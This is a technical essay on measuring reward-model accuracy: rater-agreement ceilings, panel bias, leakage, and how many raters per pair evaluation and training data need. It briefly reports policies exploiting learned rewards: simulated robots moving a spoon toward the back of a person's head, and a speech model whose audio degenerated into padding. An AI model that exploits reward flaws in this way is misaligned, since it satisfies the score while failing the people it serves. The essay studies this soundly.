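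Removing that vote changes the result on 3–2 pairs. Each of the three designers on the winning side then faces a 2–2 tie among the others and matches a coin toss half the time. Each of the two on the losing side faces a 3–1 majority for the other design and never matches. The average is 3/5 × 1/2 = 0.30, not 0.60. The 5–0 and 4–1 pairs are unaffected, so the corrected figure is

0.173 × 1 + 0.361 × 0.8 + 0.466 × 0.3 = 0.602.

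If the designers chose by coin toss, the corrected formula would give 0.50, as it should. The paper compares its majority shares with coin tossing, but it lists the coin-toss average as 0.625, which is the probability of a 3–2 split. The correct average is 0.6875, so the designers' 0.741 is about five points above coin tossing instead of 12.

The best model that Zhu and colleagues trained on these choices agreed with the five-designer majority on 61.1% of validation pairs. They place it 13 points below a single designer, but it does about as well as a designer from outside the panel, whose corrected agreement rate is 60.2%.

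The vote splits also allow a more detailed comparison. Two designers agree in six of the ten possible comparisons on a 4–1 pair and in four of ten on a 3–2 pair, so inter-rater agreement is 0.173 + 0.361 × 0.6 + 0.466 × 0.4 = 0.576. With this agreement, the normal model predicts splits of 17.4%, 35.8% and 46.8%, very close to the actual ones. The last two columns of the table are estimates from that model:

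| Designers' votes | Trained model | A sixth designer | Best possible predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 65.3% | 74% | 95% |
| 4–1 | 60.0% | 64% | 83% |
| 3–2 | 60.2% | 55% | 63% |
| All pairs | 61.1% | 61% | 76% |

The model matches a sixth designer on average but does worse on pairs where the panel was unanimous, which leave the most room for improvement. Its score may also be slightly too high, because it was the best of several versions tried on the same validation pairs.

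The true ceiling for predicting the five-designer majority is about 76%, which happens to be close to the published 74.1%. The paper's conclusion that the model captures roughly half of the available signal is therefore nearly right (11 of the 26 points between chance and the ceiling), although the 74.1% figure doesn't measure what the paper says it does.

### Estimating on some raters and scoring on others

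The corrected leave-one-out figure avoids panel bias because it uses four designers' votes to predict the fifth's, so a chance majority among the four can't raise the score. It slightly underestimates the ceiling, since four designers will sometimes favour the design that is less popular overall. Agreement rates also avoid panel bias, because they only compare different raters.

Applied to the ceiling for predicting one designer's choice, the methods give quite different answers:

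| Method | If designers tossed coins | Actual votes |
|---|---|---|
| Average majority share | 68.75% | 74.1% |
| Upper bound from agreement | 50% | 69.5% |
| Normal model | 50% | 66.2% |
| Four designers predict the fifth | 50% | 60.2% |

The average majority share exceeds the upper bound, so it can't be the ceiling for a single choice. A developer could reasonably report a range of 60% to 70%.

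Inoshita applies the same principle to emotion labels. The method randomly splits each text's annotators into two groups, estimates the ceiling from one group's labels, and scores the classifier against the other's. Without the split, the same chance variation in the votes would affect both the ceiling and the classifier's score.

Splitting doesn't remove all the uncertainty when each text has only three or four annotators, as in GoEmotions, the main dataset. With seven emotion categories, the estimated error of a perfect classifier was 25.8% when Inoshita used the raw vote shares and 39.1% with a method that corrects strongly for small panels. The tested classifier had an error of 38.8%, which is 13 points short of the ceiling by the first estimate and roughly at the ceiling by the second. Across all the methods, including some that also tried to remove annotators' mistakes, the estimated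 share of this error that no classifier could avoid ranged from 38% to an impossible 103%. Inoshita considers it safe to claim only that at least a third of the error is unavoidable.

### Listeners comparing synthetic voices

Leaving out disputed pairs can raise a ceiling even when the panel is large. *The Limits of Reference-Free Speech Quality Metrics as Evaluators and Rewards* (Asonitis, Zuluaga Gomez and colleagues, 2026) tests programs that predict which of two speech clips people will prefer. Its hardest dataset has about 2,700 pairs from four commercial text-to-speech systems, with 15 votes per pair. The paper reports a human ceiling of 0.764, which is the share of listeners who agree with the majority, counting only pairs with a clear majority.

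Selecting only pairs with a clear majority inflates the published ceiling. Suppose a clear majority means at least 11 of 15 votes. If every listener voted by tossing a coin, about 12% of pairs would still qualify, and their average majority share would be 0.758, almost the same as the published ceiling.

A second measurement suggests that the listeners' judgments were close to random. When Asonitis and colleagues randomly split each panel of 15 in half, the two halves reached the same verdict only 53% of the time. On BVCC, an older dataset in which many clips have audible defects, the halves agreed 81% of the time.

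The 53% agreement between half-panels is not a ceiling either, because both verdicts contain noise. But the two verdicts are labels of the same kind, so the earlier bounds apply, and no predictor could match a half-panel's verdict more than (1 + √0.06)/2 = 62% of the time. The full panel's verdict is somewhat more predictable. Extrapolating from half-panels of seven to the full panel of 15 puts the ceiling at no more than about 67%, and at about 64% under the normal model.

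The best single predictor scored 52.8% on all the pairs that weren't tied, while choosing the longer clip scored 52.4%. The best predictor covers about a tenth of the distance from chance to the ceiling if the ceiling is 76.4%, and about a fifth if it is 64%. Its accuracy is poor either way, but most of the apparent gap between the predictor and people comes from leaving the difficult pairs out of the human figure.

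### Accuracies on current test sets

Reward models for text usually have test sets with one vote per pair, which makes their ceilings harder to estimate. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced a widely used example, Preference Proxy Evaluations. It contains 16,038 comparisons between responses from 20 language models, collected from 6,120 visitors to Chatbot Arena (now Arena). Accuracy is calculated without ties but includes disputed pairs, which can't be identified from single votes.

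The best reward model in the 2024 results reached 66.6%, and a group of language models acting as judges reached 68.6%. These data alone don't determine a ceiling. Using MT-Bench's 81% agreement rate would give a ceiling of about 86%, but the 20 models here were all strong, so their responses were probably closer in quality and the real ceiling is probably lower. If a predictor can reach 68.6%, the average |u| is at least 0.372, so two voters who both express a preference must agree at least (1 + 0.372²)/2 = 57% of the time.

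Newer results on other test sets range from 60% to 87.5%, but they are hard to compare because the developers made different choices about which pairs to leave out:

| Test set | Accuracy | Pairs left out | What is known about the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference Proxy Evaluations (2024) | 66.6% for the best reward model | Ties | One vote per pair, so no direct estimate |
| Arena prompts in *DualEval* (2026) | 71.5–87.5%, depending on the subject | Ties | No published agreement rate |
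| HelpSteer3 in *R-Align* (2026) | 73–76% | Disputed pairs | The filter inflates agreement |
| Graphic designs (2026) | 61.1% | None | About 76% |
| Research proposals (2026) | 60% for the best model | Uncertain judgments and small differences | At least 77% |

*DualEval* (2026) compares a proprietary reward model with a public one on the same human votes. The proprietary model was right on 87.5% of mathematics pairs and 73.9% of coding pairs, compared with 70.8% and 57.3% for the public model. The labels alone cannot explain the public model's low accuracy on coding, because the proprietary model did better on the same votes. With only 120 mathematics pairs, the margin of error around 87.5% is about six points.

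The reward models in *R-Align* (2026), which write out their reasoning before choosing, reach 73–76% accuracy on HelpSteer3. The weighted kappa of 0.890 that the dataset's developers reported is not a reliable ceiling for comparison, because their filter inflated it. Estimating a ceiling for this test set would require fresh votes on its pairs from people whose labels were not used in the filtering.

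These removals can change a ceiling by more than reward models differ in accuracy. On MT-Bench, replacing ties with coin tosses would lower the normal-model ceiling for a single vote from 86% to 78%. In the graphic-design data, leaving out the 3–2 pairs would raise the ceiling against the panel's majority from 76% to 87%, but it would raise the trained model's accuracy by less than one percentage point. The model would then seem further below the ceiling, even though its predictions were the same.

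The last row of the table is from another dataset, TASTE, which Baig, Joren and Benton (August 2026) built to test whether AI models can judge proposals for AI safety research. Ten researchers scored 135 proposals written by a language model, with four researchers per prompt. The researchers first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept pairs of proposals on which one researcher was strongly confident and gave scores at least two points apart on a five-point scale, and they treated that researcher's preference as the correct answer. They also limited how often any one proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs.

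To estimate human accuracy, they compared these answers with scores from the two researchers in the other discussion pair, leaving out ties. The two sides agreed on 77% of the 85 pairs. This avoids panel bias because the people who checked an answer had no part in selecting it. However, 77% is still an agreement rate, so it is a lower bound on the ceiling.

Before discussion and filtering, researchers agreed on only 53% of preferences between proposals for the same prompt. Taken at face value, that rate caps any predictor's accuracy at 62%. Discussion and filtering raised the ceiling to at least 77%, but left Baig and colleagues with a test that covers only clear cases.

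The estimate is also imprecise. It could have been anywhere from 70% to 82%, depending on which pairs were removed to limit repeated proposals. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 correct answers, so the test partly measures how well a model predicts that person. The best model in the August results, Anthropic's Fable 5, scored 60%, which was probably below the human rate even with a margin of error of about ten points.

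### Accuracy above the ceiling

No predictor can beat a true ceiling except by luck on a small test set. Inoshita treats an accuracy clearly above an estimated ceiling as a warning that the ceiling may be wrong, the test labels may have leaked into training, or the ceiling and the accuracy may refer to different kinds of label.

The speech study has an example of mismatched labels. On BVCC, Asonitis and colleagues report a human ceiling of 88.7%, but the predictor SCOREQ reached 90.9% and a combination of predictors reached 92.1%. The ceiling is how often one listener agrees with the majority. The predictors were scored on picking the clip with the higher average rating, which is less noisy than one listener's opinion, so the ceiling does not apply to them.

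Leakage is harder to detect, because a score below the ceiling doesn't rule it out. Suppose the ceiling for single votes is 80%, and a reward model has memorized the votes on 15% of the test pairs. If it reaches the ceiling on the rest, its accuracy is 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.80 = 83%, which is suspicious because it exceeds the ceiling. But if its accuracy on the rest is 70%, the same leak produces 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.70 = 74.5%, which is below the ceiling.

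Frick and colleagues acknowledge that their public test set could well have leaked, and they suggest collecting new votes. New votes on the old pairs would be especially informative, because a model that had memorized individual voters' odd choices would score lower on them than on the original votes, while a model that had learned general preferences should do as well on both.

A model can also legitimately exceed a ceiling for shared predictions by using information about the raters. When Baig and colleagues showed models examples of the researchers' earlier judgments, the models often checked which techniques particular researchers liked. Because 38 answers came from one person, that could help a model on this test without making it a better judge of research. The ceiling for known raters applies in that case.

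### Correct answers and shared biases

Disagreement among raters doesn't limit accuracy when a program can check the answer. Suppose 60% of people prefer an elegant but wrong solution to a clumsy correct one. A reward model that picks the correct solution scores 40% against their votes on that pair and 100% against the checker.

Preference Proxy Evaluations includes a separate set of tasks whose answers can be checked. Four language models answered benchmark questions in mathematics, science, coding, general knowledge and instruction following, and each benchmark's own tests marked the answers right or wrong. In 2024, the reward model that scored highest on human votes chose the correct answer over an incorrect one in 79% of mathematics pairs, but in only 59% of pairs from GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. The ceiling on these pairs is essentially 100%, so the low GPQA score was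 a weakness of the reward model.

A ceiling also doesn't measure whether the raters' shared preferences are good. If everybody favours the longer response, agreement is perfect, the ceiling is 100%, and a reward model can reach it by counting words. Frick and colleagues tested a simple baseline that scored answers by verbosity. It picked the correct program in only 31% of coding pairs, so raters who all preferred longer answers would have favoured the wrong program in more than two thirds of those pairs. Adding raters with the same preference would make the ceiling estimate more precise but would not fix this problem.

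### Accuracy and the quality of the trained policy

The policy is the model that a developer trains on a reward model's scores. A reward model can be very accurate on held-out pairs and still produce a bad policy, because training pushes the policy toward behaviour that the pairs didn't cover.

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this with simulated robots. The researchers generated 52,326 preferences from a known true reward and trained a reward model on them. They then trained one policy on the reward model and, for comparison, another on the true reward.

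| Task | Reward model's test accuracy | Success when trained on the reward model | Success when trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In the feeding task, nearly all the example movements approached the mouth from the front. The reward model learned to reward moving the spoon further in that direction instead of closeness to the mouth. Both rules reward the same movements while the spoon is in front of the face. But to maximize the learned reward, the policy moved the spoon toward the back of the person's head, where the rules differ. In all three tasks, the reward model scored the failing policy trained on it higher than the successful one, so poor optimization did not cause the failures.

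These robots are much simpler than language models, and the experiment is four years old, but the reason for the failure applies more generally. Test accuracy is an average over the pairs in the test set, and training can push a policy toward the cases where the reward model is wrong.

A reward model that ranks everything correctly can also be a poor teacher. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, study reward variance, which measures how widely a reward model's scores vary over the responses that the policy is likely to write. Suppose a policy gives one of three answers with equal probability, and their true order from worst to best is X, Y, Z:

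| | X | Y | Z | Pairs ranked correctly | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reward model | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 3 of 3 | 0.00007 |
| Second reward model | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 2 of 3 | 0.127 |

The first model is perfectly accurate, but it hardly rewards the policy for preferring Z to X. The second misranks the two better answers but strongly discourages the worst one. Razin and colleagues prove a lower bound on the time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount. The bound grows as the reward variance shrinks, in proportion to the inverse cube root of the variance. In this example, it is about 12 times as large for the first model.

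Multiplying all of the first model's scores by a constant would fix the problem in this example, so the researchers put scores on a common scale before comparing reward models in their experiments. The problem remains when a reward model separates some responses well but not the ones that a particular policy tends to produce. As a result, the best reward model for one language model may train another slowly. The proof that a less accurate reward model can be better for training relies on a simplified policy and exact gradients, but experiments with language models of up to 8 billion parameters agreed with the theory. In some experiments, training on a learned reward model even led to better performance than training on the true reward.

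Evidence on how well accuracy predicts policy quality in practice is mixed. Frick and colleagues used nine reward models to train nine copies of the same language model, then collected 12,190 votes on the results. Accuracy on human preferences was the best predictor of which copies people liked, and their evaluations reached a correlation of 0.77 with the votes. With only nine reward models, the 95% interval for that correlation is about 0.2 to 0.95. They also trained the copies on a fixed set of responses, which gives a policy less chance to exploit a reward model's mistakes.

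*Probing Preference Representations* (2025) found correlations above 0.8 between scores on its own benchmark and the quality of the trained models. Its ten reward models varied in size and were trained on 50,000 to 400,000 preferences, so some were probably much better than others in every respect. In *R-Align*, accuracy on HelpSteer3 correlated at only 0.37 with policy performance, but the reward models all scored between 73% and 76%, which left little variation in accuracy to correlate with performance. A score that also required sound reasons for each choice correlated at 0.95.

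How well a reward model's accuracy predicts policy performance also depends on the test set. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) found that accuracy on one multilingual benchmark explained less than 10% of the variance in policy performance, while accuracy on its own benchmark of cultural knowledge explained more than 60%. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) found that rankings of reward models on two older sets of personal preferences had rank correlations of only 0.03 to 0.14 with the rankings of policies trained using those models. The correlation was higher on its new benchmark, but still only 0.37.

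The speech study shows that a good predictor can become a bad reward. SCOREQ was the most accurate single predictor on BVCC, at 90.9%. When Asonitis and colleagues trained a modern speech model to maximize it, the SCOREQ score rose almost to its best possible value while the audio degenerated into padding. Listeners' ratings of the trained model, on a scale like the one used to rate chess players, fell from 2,098 to 1,675. This happened partly because SCOREQ was no better than chance on clean modern speech. But another predictor, Distill-MOS, was also close to chance there, at 51.7%, and training on it did no measurable harm.

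## How many raters per pair a test set needs

A developer with a fixed budget for a test set can buy labels for more pairs or more labels per pair. Getting a trustworthy verdict on every pair takes far more raters per pair than estimating only a reward model's average accuracy.

### Verdicts on individual pairs

Averaging the labels of k raters leaves the pair component unchanged and divides the rest of the variance by k. Under random coding the total variance is 1, so the reliability r of a single label is simply the pair component. The reliability of the average is

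reliability of k raters = r / (r + (1 − r)/k) = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

This is the Spearman–Brown formula, which psychologists use to predict how much a longer test would help. In an example from Stanford AIMS Lab, a 50-question benchmark with a reliability of 0.80 would reach 0.89 with 100 questions and 0.94 with 200. Solving for k gives the number of raters needed for a target reliability T:

k = [T / (1 − T)] × [(1 − r) / r].

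For a target of 0.8, a common convention, the first factor is 4. For a target of 0.9 it is 9.

| Single-rater reliability | Where the value comes from | Raters for 0.8 | Raters for 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.46 | The illustrative case, close to OpenAI's two datasets | 5 | 11 |
| 0.26 | Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers | 12 | 26 |
| 0.08 | Readers judging five qualities of short stories | 46 | 104 |

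For the 60 pairs of stories, 46 readers per pair would mean 2,760 judgments of each quality instead of the 420 the researchers collected. Rather than collect that many, a developer might prefer to accept that readers hardly agree about these stories.

Even at a reliability of 0.8, some verdicts are wrong. In the illustrative case, under the normal model, a majority of five raters picks the more popular response on 88% of pairs. Most of the errors are on close pairs, where they matter least.

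The k raters also have to be different people. If one rater labels a pair k times, only the occasion noise averages out, and the reliability is 0.46 / (0.46 + 0.24 + 0.30/k). Two labels from one person give a reliability of 0.54, compared with 0.63 for one label each from two people. Even with unlimited repeats, reliability would not exceed 0.46/0.70 = 0.66, because that person's own tastes would remain in the average.

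Reliable verdicts are worth the money when somebody will act on individual pairs. For example, an engineer may want to read the pairs a reward model got wrong without finding that half of the "errors" are labels most raters would disagree with. But most test sets are used to compute an average.

### Average accuracy

An average over many items can be reliable even when the individual ratings are not. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, collected nearly 140,000 ratings of machine translations from professional translators. When two translators ranked 13 English–Chinese systems on a single document, their rankings had an average correlation of only 0.29 (Kendall's tau). Ignoring ties, they put about 65% of the pairs of systems in the same order. When each translator's ratings were averaged over all the documents both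 had rated, the correlation was 0.85, or about 92% of pairs in the same order.

The same thing happens with a reward model's accuracy. Suppose a test set has n pairs with k labels each, and the model's score on a pair is the share of those labels that it matches. Let c be the probability that a randomly drawn rater picks the response that the model scores higher. Two things make the measured accuracy vary from one test set to another. The pairs differ in c, which gives a between-pair variance, and each label is a chance draw with variance c(1 − c), whose average is the within-pair variance. If every label comes from a different, independently chosen rater,

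variance of measured accuracy = (between-pair variance + within-pair variance / k) / n.

More labels per pair reduce only the within-pair part, while more pairs reduce both. If pairs cost nothing, the developer should therefore buy one label for each. But pairs usually cost something, since somebody has to collect and check the prompts and generate the responses. For a given budget, n is the budget divided by (pair cost + k × label cost). Substituting this into the formula and multiplying out leaves two terms that depend on k:

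k × label cost × between-pair variance + (pair cost × within-pair variance) / k.

One term grows with k and the other shrinks. Their sum is smallest where they are equal, which gives

best k = √[(pair cost × within-pair variance) / (label cost × between-pair variance)].

Take the all-or-nothing population from the derivation of the ceiling, where raters are unanimous on 46% of pairs and evenly split on 54%. A perfect reward model has c = 1 on the unanimous pairs and c = 0.5 on the others. The between-pair variance is 0.46 × 0.54 × 0.5² = 0.062, and the within-pair variance is 0.54 × 0.25 = 0.135. If a pair costs as much as four labels, the best k is √(4 × 0.135/0.062) ≈ 2.9, or about three raters. If it costs as much as one label, the best k is 1.5, so one rater or two. With a budget equal to the price of 5,000 labels, the 95% margins of error are:

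| Raters per pair | Pairs are free | A pair costs one label | A pair costs four labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±1.2 points | ±1.7 points | ±2.8 points |
| 2 | ±1.4 | ±1.7 | ±2.4 |
| 3 | ±1.6 | ±1.8 | ±2.4 |
| 5 | ±1.8 | ±2.0 | ±2.5 |
| 12 | ±2.6 | ±2.7 | ±3.0 |

The margin of error changes little near the best k, so a rough estimate of the costs is good enough. When a pair costs as much as four labels, a developer who buys five labels per pair to get reliable verdicts on individual pairs widens the margin on the average by only 0.1 points. When pairs are free, the same choice widens it by half.

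To use the formula on real data, a developer needs only the inter-rater agreement *a* and the reward model's approximate accuracy. Two raters disagree on a pair with probability 2c(1 − c), so the within-pair variance is half the disagreement rate, (1 − a)/2. The between-pair variance is the total variance of a single match or mismatch, accuracy × (1 − accuracy), minus the within-pair variance. With a = 0.73 and a pair that costs as much as four labels, the best k is 2.4 for a reward model with 65% accuracy and 4.6 for one with 80%. More accurate models justify more raters per pair because they match the majority on nearly every pair, which leaves less variation between pairs.

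Language models can write responses for a few cents, so pairs are often cheap compared with human labels. Preference Proxy Evaluations uses a single vote on each of about 16,000 pairs, which is a sensible design for measuring accuracy. The margin of error for its best reward model is about 0.7 points. For long research reports, though, producing two reports and checking the request could cost more than several raters' opinions.

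### Comparing two reward models

Often the developer only needs to know which of two reward models is better, not precisely how accurate each one is. In *Don't Label Twice*, Dorner and Hardt (2024) proved that, with a fixed and large enough label budget, collecting one label per item gives the best chance of identifying the better of two yes-or-no classifiers when each item is scored by majority vote. The theorem defines the correct answer as the majority view of the whole population of annotators, and assumes that each label is independent and more likely to be right than wrong. They mention reward modelling as an important case of this kind of classification.

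The 84–16 population described earlier gives a rough version of the argument. Noise in the labels shrinks the measured gap between two models. With single labels, the measured gap is 0.84 − 0.16 = 0.68 of the true gap. A majority of three is right 93% of the time, which raises the measured gap by 27%, to 0.86 of the true gap. But for the same total number of labels, three per pair leave a third as many pairs, so the margin of error grows by a factor of about √3, or 73%, which outweighs the larger gap. Dorner and Hardt show that a majority of three can enlarge the measured gap by at most 50%, however noisy the labels.

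Their full proof treats rare errors more exactly and covers only large budgets. For smaller budgets, they checked nearly five billion combinations of accuracy, gap and label quality by computer, and single labels were consistently best. In one example, labels are right 75% of the time and the best classifier leads by ten points in accuracy. A budget of 1,500 single labels is enough to pick it out from more than 17 others with at least 95% probability.

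Collecting a third label only when the first two differ gives the same verdicts as always taking a majority of three, and at 73% agreement it reduces the average number of labels per pair from 3 to 2.27. Dorner and Hardt suggest that schemes like this could make repeated labels more competitive. In the 84–16 population, this scheme still does worse than single labels by the rough argument, since √2.27 ≈ 1.51 is larger than 1.27.

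Riley and colleagues had reached a similar recommendation from real ratings. They simulated many smaller studies by drawing subsets of ratings from a dataset in which three translators had rated every document. They measured stable ranking probability, which is how often a repeat of a study preserves the order of every pair of systems that differed significantly in the first study. Studies with one rating per item were consistently more stable than studies with two ratings per item and half as many documents. Riley and colleagues did not test more than two ratings per item. Their raters were also experts in the task, so crowdworkers could give a different result.

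They also found that one translator should rate all the systems' versions of the same document. For English–German, this roughly doubled stability compared with assigning the versions freely. Developers get the equivalent benefit by scoring both reward models against the same labels, so that an unusual vote affects both.

Dorner and Hardt list exceptions to the theorem, and one is common with preference labels. If pairs are expensive, several labels per pair can be better, as in the cost formula. This applies especially when the developer already has both models and can run them before paying raters. The developer can then skip pairs where the models prefer the same response, because a label on such a pair raises or lowers both scores equally and doesn't help show which model is better.

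For example, suppose that a pair costs as much as one label and the models differ on 20% of pairs. On those pairs, the better model matches 55% of labels and the pair component is 0.30. The models' accuracies then differ by 0.20 × (0.55 − 0.45) = 2 points. With a budget of 5,000 labels, three designs give these margins for the difference:

| What the raters label | Pairs made | Labels bought | 95% margin |
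|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair, once | 2,500 | 2,500 | ±1.8 points |
| Only pairs where the models differ, once | 4,167 | 833 | ±1.4 points |
| Only pairs where the models differ, three times | 3,125 | 1,875 | ±1.1 points |

Three raters per pair are worth paying for here because the developer has to make five pairs to find one that distinguishes the models. A public test set can't select pairs this way, since nobody knows in advance which pairs will distinguish future models.

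Close pairs are another exception. Suppose model X sides with the majority of the population on 12% of pairs where model Y does not, and Y does so on 10% where X does not, so X is better by that standard. But raters split 60 to 40 on X's pairs and 90 to 10 on Y's. With single labels, X gains 0.12 × 0.20 = 2.4 points and Y gains 0.10 × 0.80 = 8 points, so Y scores 5.6 points higher. Collecting single labels on more pairs makes that result more certain. A majority vote would need more than 40 raters per pair to put X ahead.

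Whether this is an error depends on what the reward model is meant to predict. Y predicts more individual raters' choices, while X predicts more majority verdicts. A developer who cares about how many people a reward model satisfies can keep the single labels and accept that Y is better.

### The number of distinct raters

The calculations so far assumed a new rater for every label. Real projects reuse raters, and a reward model agrees with some of them more than others. Random coding doesn't remove this difference, because a match with the reward model means the same thing on every pair. In the story study, a reward model that always favoured the reasoning models would score 43 points higher against one reader than against another.

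With R raters who share the work equally, the variance of the measured accuracy gains a third term:

between-pair variance / n + rater variance / R + remaining variance / (n × k).

As with the win rate in the bootstrap example, the middle term falls only when more people take part. Suppose raters' match rates with the reward model have a standard deviation of 5 points, an assumed value, so the rater variance is 0.0025. For 714 pairs with three labels each, from the all-or-nothing population, the margins are:

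| Distinct raters | Labels per rater | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 214 | ±3.9 points |
| 50 | 43 | ±2.8 points |
| 200 | 11 | ±2.5 points |
| 2,142 | 1 | ±2.4 points |

Ten raters would leave a margin of ±3.1 points even with unlimited pairs. Going from 10 to 50 raters narrows the margin far more than any change in the number of labels per pair could, and it requires no extra labels.

New raters cost money to recruit and train. The square-root rule also applies here, with the cost of a rater replacing the cost of a pair. If adding a rater costs as much as 30 labels, pairs are free, and each pair gets one label, the best workload is √(30 × 0.195/0.0025) ≈ 48 labels per rater. A budget equal to the cost of 5,000 labels then pays for 64 raters and gives a margin of ±2.0 points. Spending the same budget on ten raters gives ±3.3 points, although it buys about 1,600 more labels.

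AI judges show the same pattern in an extreme form. In a safety benchmark that Messing analysed, the choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the final score, and judges' differing reactions to particular items accounted for another 16.7%. Using three judges and three wordings of the instructions instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49% but require nine times as many judgments. Using five wordings and repeating every judgment eight times would cut it by only another 5% and require 120 times as many judgments as the original design. Human raters may differ less than these three judges did, but a pilot study can measure this in the same way.

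When a developer compares two reward models on the same labels, a rater who agrees with both models more than average does not distort the comparison, but variance among raters in which model they agree with more does. That variance is often smaller than the variance in overall agreement, though it too falls only with more raters.

### Experiments that favour many raters per item

Other researchers recommend dozens of raters per item. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, asked how a test should divide a fixed number of ratings among items. Almost no dataset has enough ratings per item to answer this directly, so they fitted statistical distributions to existing datasets, including offensiveness ratings of tweets and toxicity ratings of online comments. They then simulated a panel of raters, a model A whose answers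 followed the same distribution as the raters', and a slightly distorted model B. A good design should reliably detect that A is better.

When each model's error was the distance between its average answer and the raters' average, spending the budget on fewer items with up to 100 ratings each often gave the clearest results. With 1,000 items, the test needed at least 25 raters per item to reach significance. More items with fewer ratings worked better when the models were compared only by the number of items on which each was closer to the raters. Small changes in an item's average rating seldom change which model is closer, although they always change the distance.

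The choice of measure can matter even more for preference labels. Suppose 70% of raters prefer response A. One model correctly predicts a share of 70%, while another is overconfident and predicts 100%. The developer measures the average distance between each prediction and the share of votes that A receives:

| Raters per pair | Model that predicts 70% | Model that predicts 100% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
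| 2 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.30 |

With one rater per pair, the overconfident model looks better, and adding pairs would only make this wrong ranking seem more certain. The developer could fix this by buying more labels per pair, but changing the measure is cheaper. Squared distance ranks the models correctly even with single labels, at 0.21 for the better model and 0.30 for the overconfident one. Ordinary accuracy can't distinguish the two models, since both predict that A will win.

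The numbers are also high because of how the simulations represent models. Each simulated model gives as many answers per item as there are raters, so adding ratings also makes the model's own average steadier. A reward model normally gives a pair the same two scores every time, so more raters cannot make its output steadier. Model B is also worse in much the same way on every item, so a few items are enough to detect the difference. In the cost formula, this means the between-pair variance of the difference is low, which raises the best k. A real reward model can be better than another at code and worse at poems, so a developer needs many pairs to tell which is better overall.

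Homan and colleagues also treated every rating as though it came from a new person, which they named as a limitation. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, removed this limitation by resampling real raters. One of their datasets, DICES, has 350 chatbot conversations that the same 123 people all rated for safety. Another has 107,620 online comments, which raters had judged for toxicity in batches of 20. They made model B worse by randomly changing 30% of its answers, then looked for the smallest budget that could distinguish A from B. They ran each test twice, once drawing raters afresh for every item and once keeping track of who had rated what.

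| Dataset and measure | Best raters per item, untracked | Best raters per item, tracked | Smallest budget, untracked | Smallest budget, tracked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICES, distance between label distributions | 40 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| DICES, accuracy of the most common label | 40 | 40 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Toxicity, distance between label distributions | 9 | 20 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Toxicity, accuracy of the most common label | 1 | 1 | 500 | 2,500 |

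The rise from 40 to 100 on DICES happens because the tracked version draws one group of raters and has all of them rate every conversation. The number of raters per item is therefore the total number of raters, and the only way to reduce the rater term is to put more people on each item. A developer who gives different pairs to different people can instead have 100 raters with one label per pair.

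The exact figure of 100 is also uncertain. It was the largest number tested, so the best value could be higher. With a budget of 1,000 labels, using 100 raters leaves only ten conversations, which may be enough to detect random damage to a simulated model but would be a poor sample of what users ask. The researchers also tested only multiples of 20 above ten raters and chose the number with the lowest p-value in simulations with 1,000 repetitions, so neighbouring values might have done nearly as well.

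The toxicity results are closer to the case of measuring a reward model's accuracy. One rater per item was still the best choice after the researchers kept track of raters, but the required budget rose fivefold. Ignoring the rater term would have made the test set much too small, even with the right number of raters per item.

### Extra labels on a random subset

A developer can't estimate the accuracy ceiling from only one label per pair. Dorner and Hardt suggest first collecting several labels for each item in a small sample, to find and fix unclear instructions and disagreements before the main project. If the sample is random and the instructions don't change afterwards, the developer can also use it to estimate the variance components.

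Collecting extra labels on a random subset of pairs reduces precision only slightly. Suppose the budget is 5,000 labels and adding a pair uses as much of it as one label. The developer could collect five labels on each of 200 random pairs and one on each of 1,900 others. Counting only the first label on every pair, the margin for the all-or-nothing population is ±1.9 points, compared with ±1.7 if the whole budget went to 2,500 pairs with one label each. The developer could use the 200 pairs to estimate inter-rater agreement to within about four points and to see how often raters split evenly, which helps to narrow the range for the ceiling, provided the developer allows for panel bias.

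## How many raters per pair training data needs

A reward model learns from thousands of pairs, so ordinary votes on similar pairs can offset an unusual vote on one. The labels on individual pairs can therefore be very noisy, provided the noise doesn't consistently favour one kind of response.

### Random errors and errors with a pattern

Suppose 55% of attentive raters prefer the shorter of two answers, but raters are careless on one pair in five. If careless raters pick at random, the shorter answer gets 0.8 × 0.55 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 54% of the votes and still wins. If they pick the longer answer because it looks more thorough, the shorter one gets only 0.8 × 0.55 = 44%. The reward model then wrongly learns to score the longer answer higher, and more labels from the same raters will make it more confident in that ranking.

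If a share η of labels flips at random, a response that p of raters prefer receives η + (1 − 2η)p of the votes, so the majority preference stays the same whenever η is below 0.5. With enough data, a reward model trained on randomly flipped labels can therefore become as accurate as one trained on clean labels, though it learns more slowly. Noise in the test labels, however, lowers the accuracy ceiling.

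### What a noisy label is worth

If a label counts as +1 when it picks the pair's majority favourite and −1 when it picks the other response, clean labels average 1 and labels with a flip rate of η average 1 − 2η. A signal half as strong takes four times as many labels to measure equally well, so a noisy label carries roughly (1 − 2η)² as much information as a clean one.

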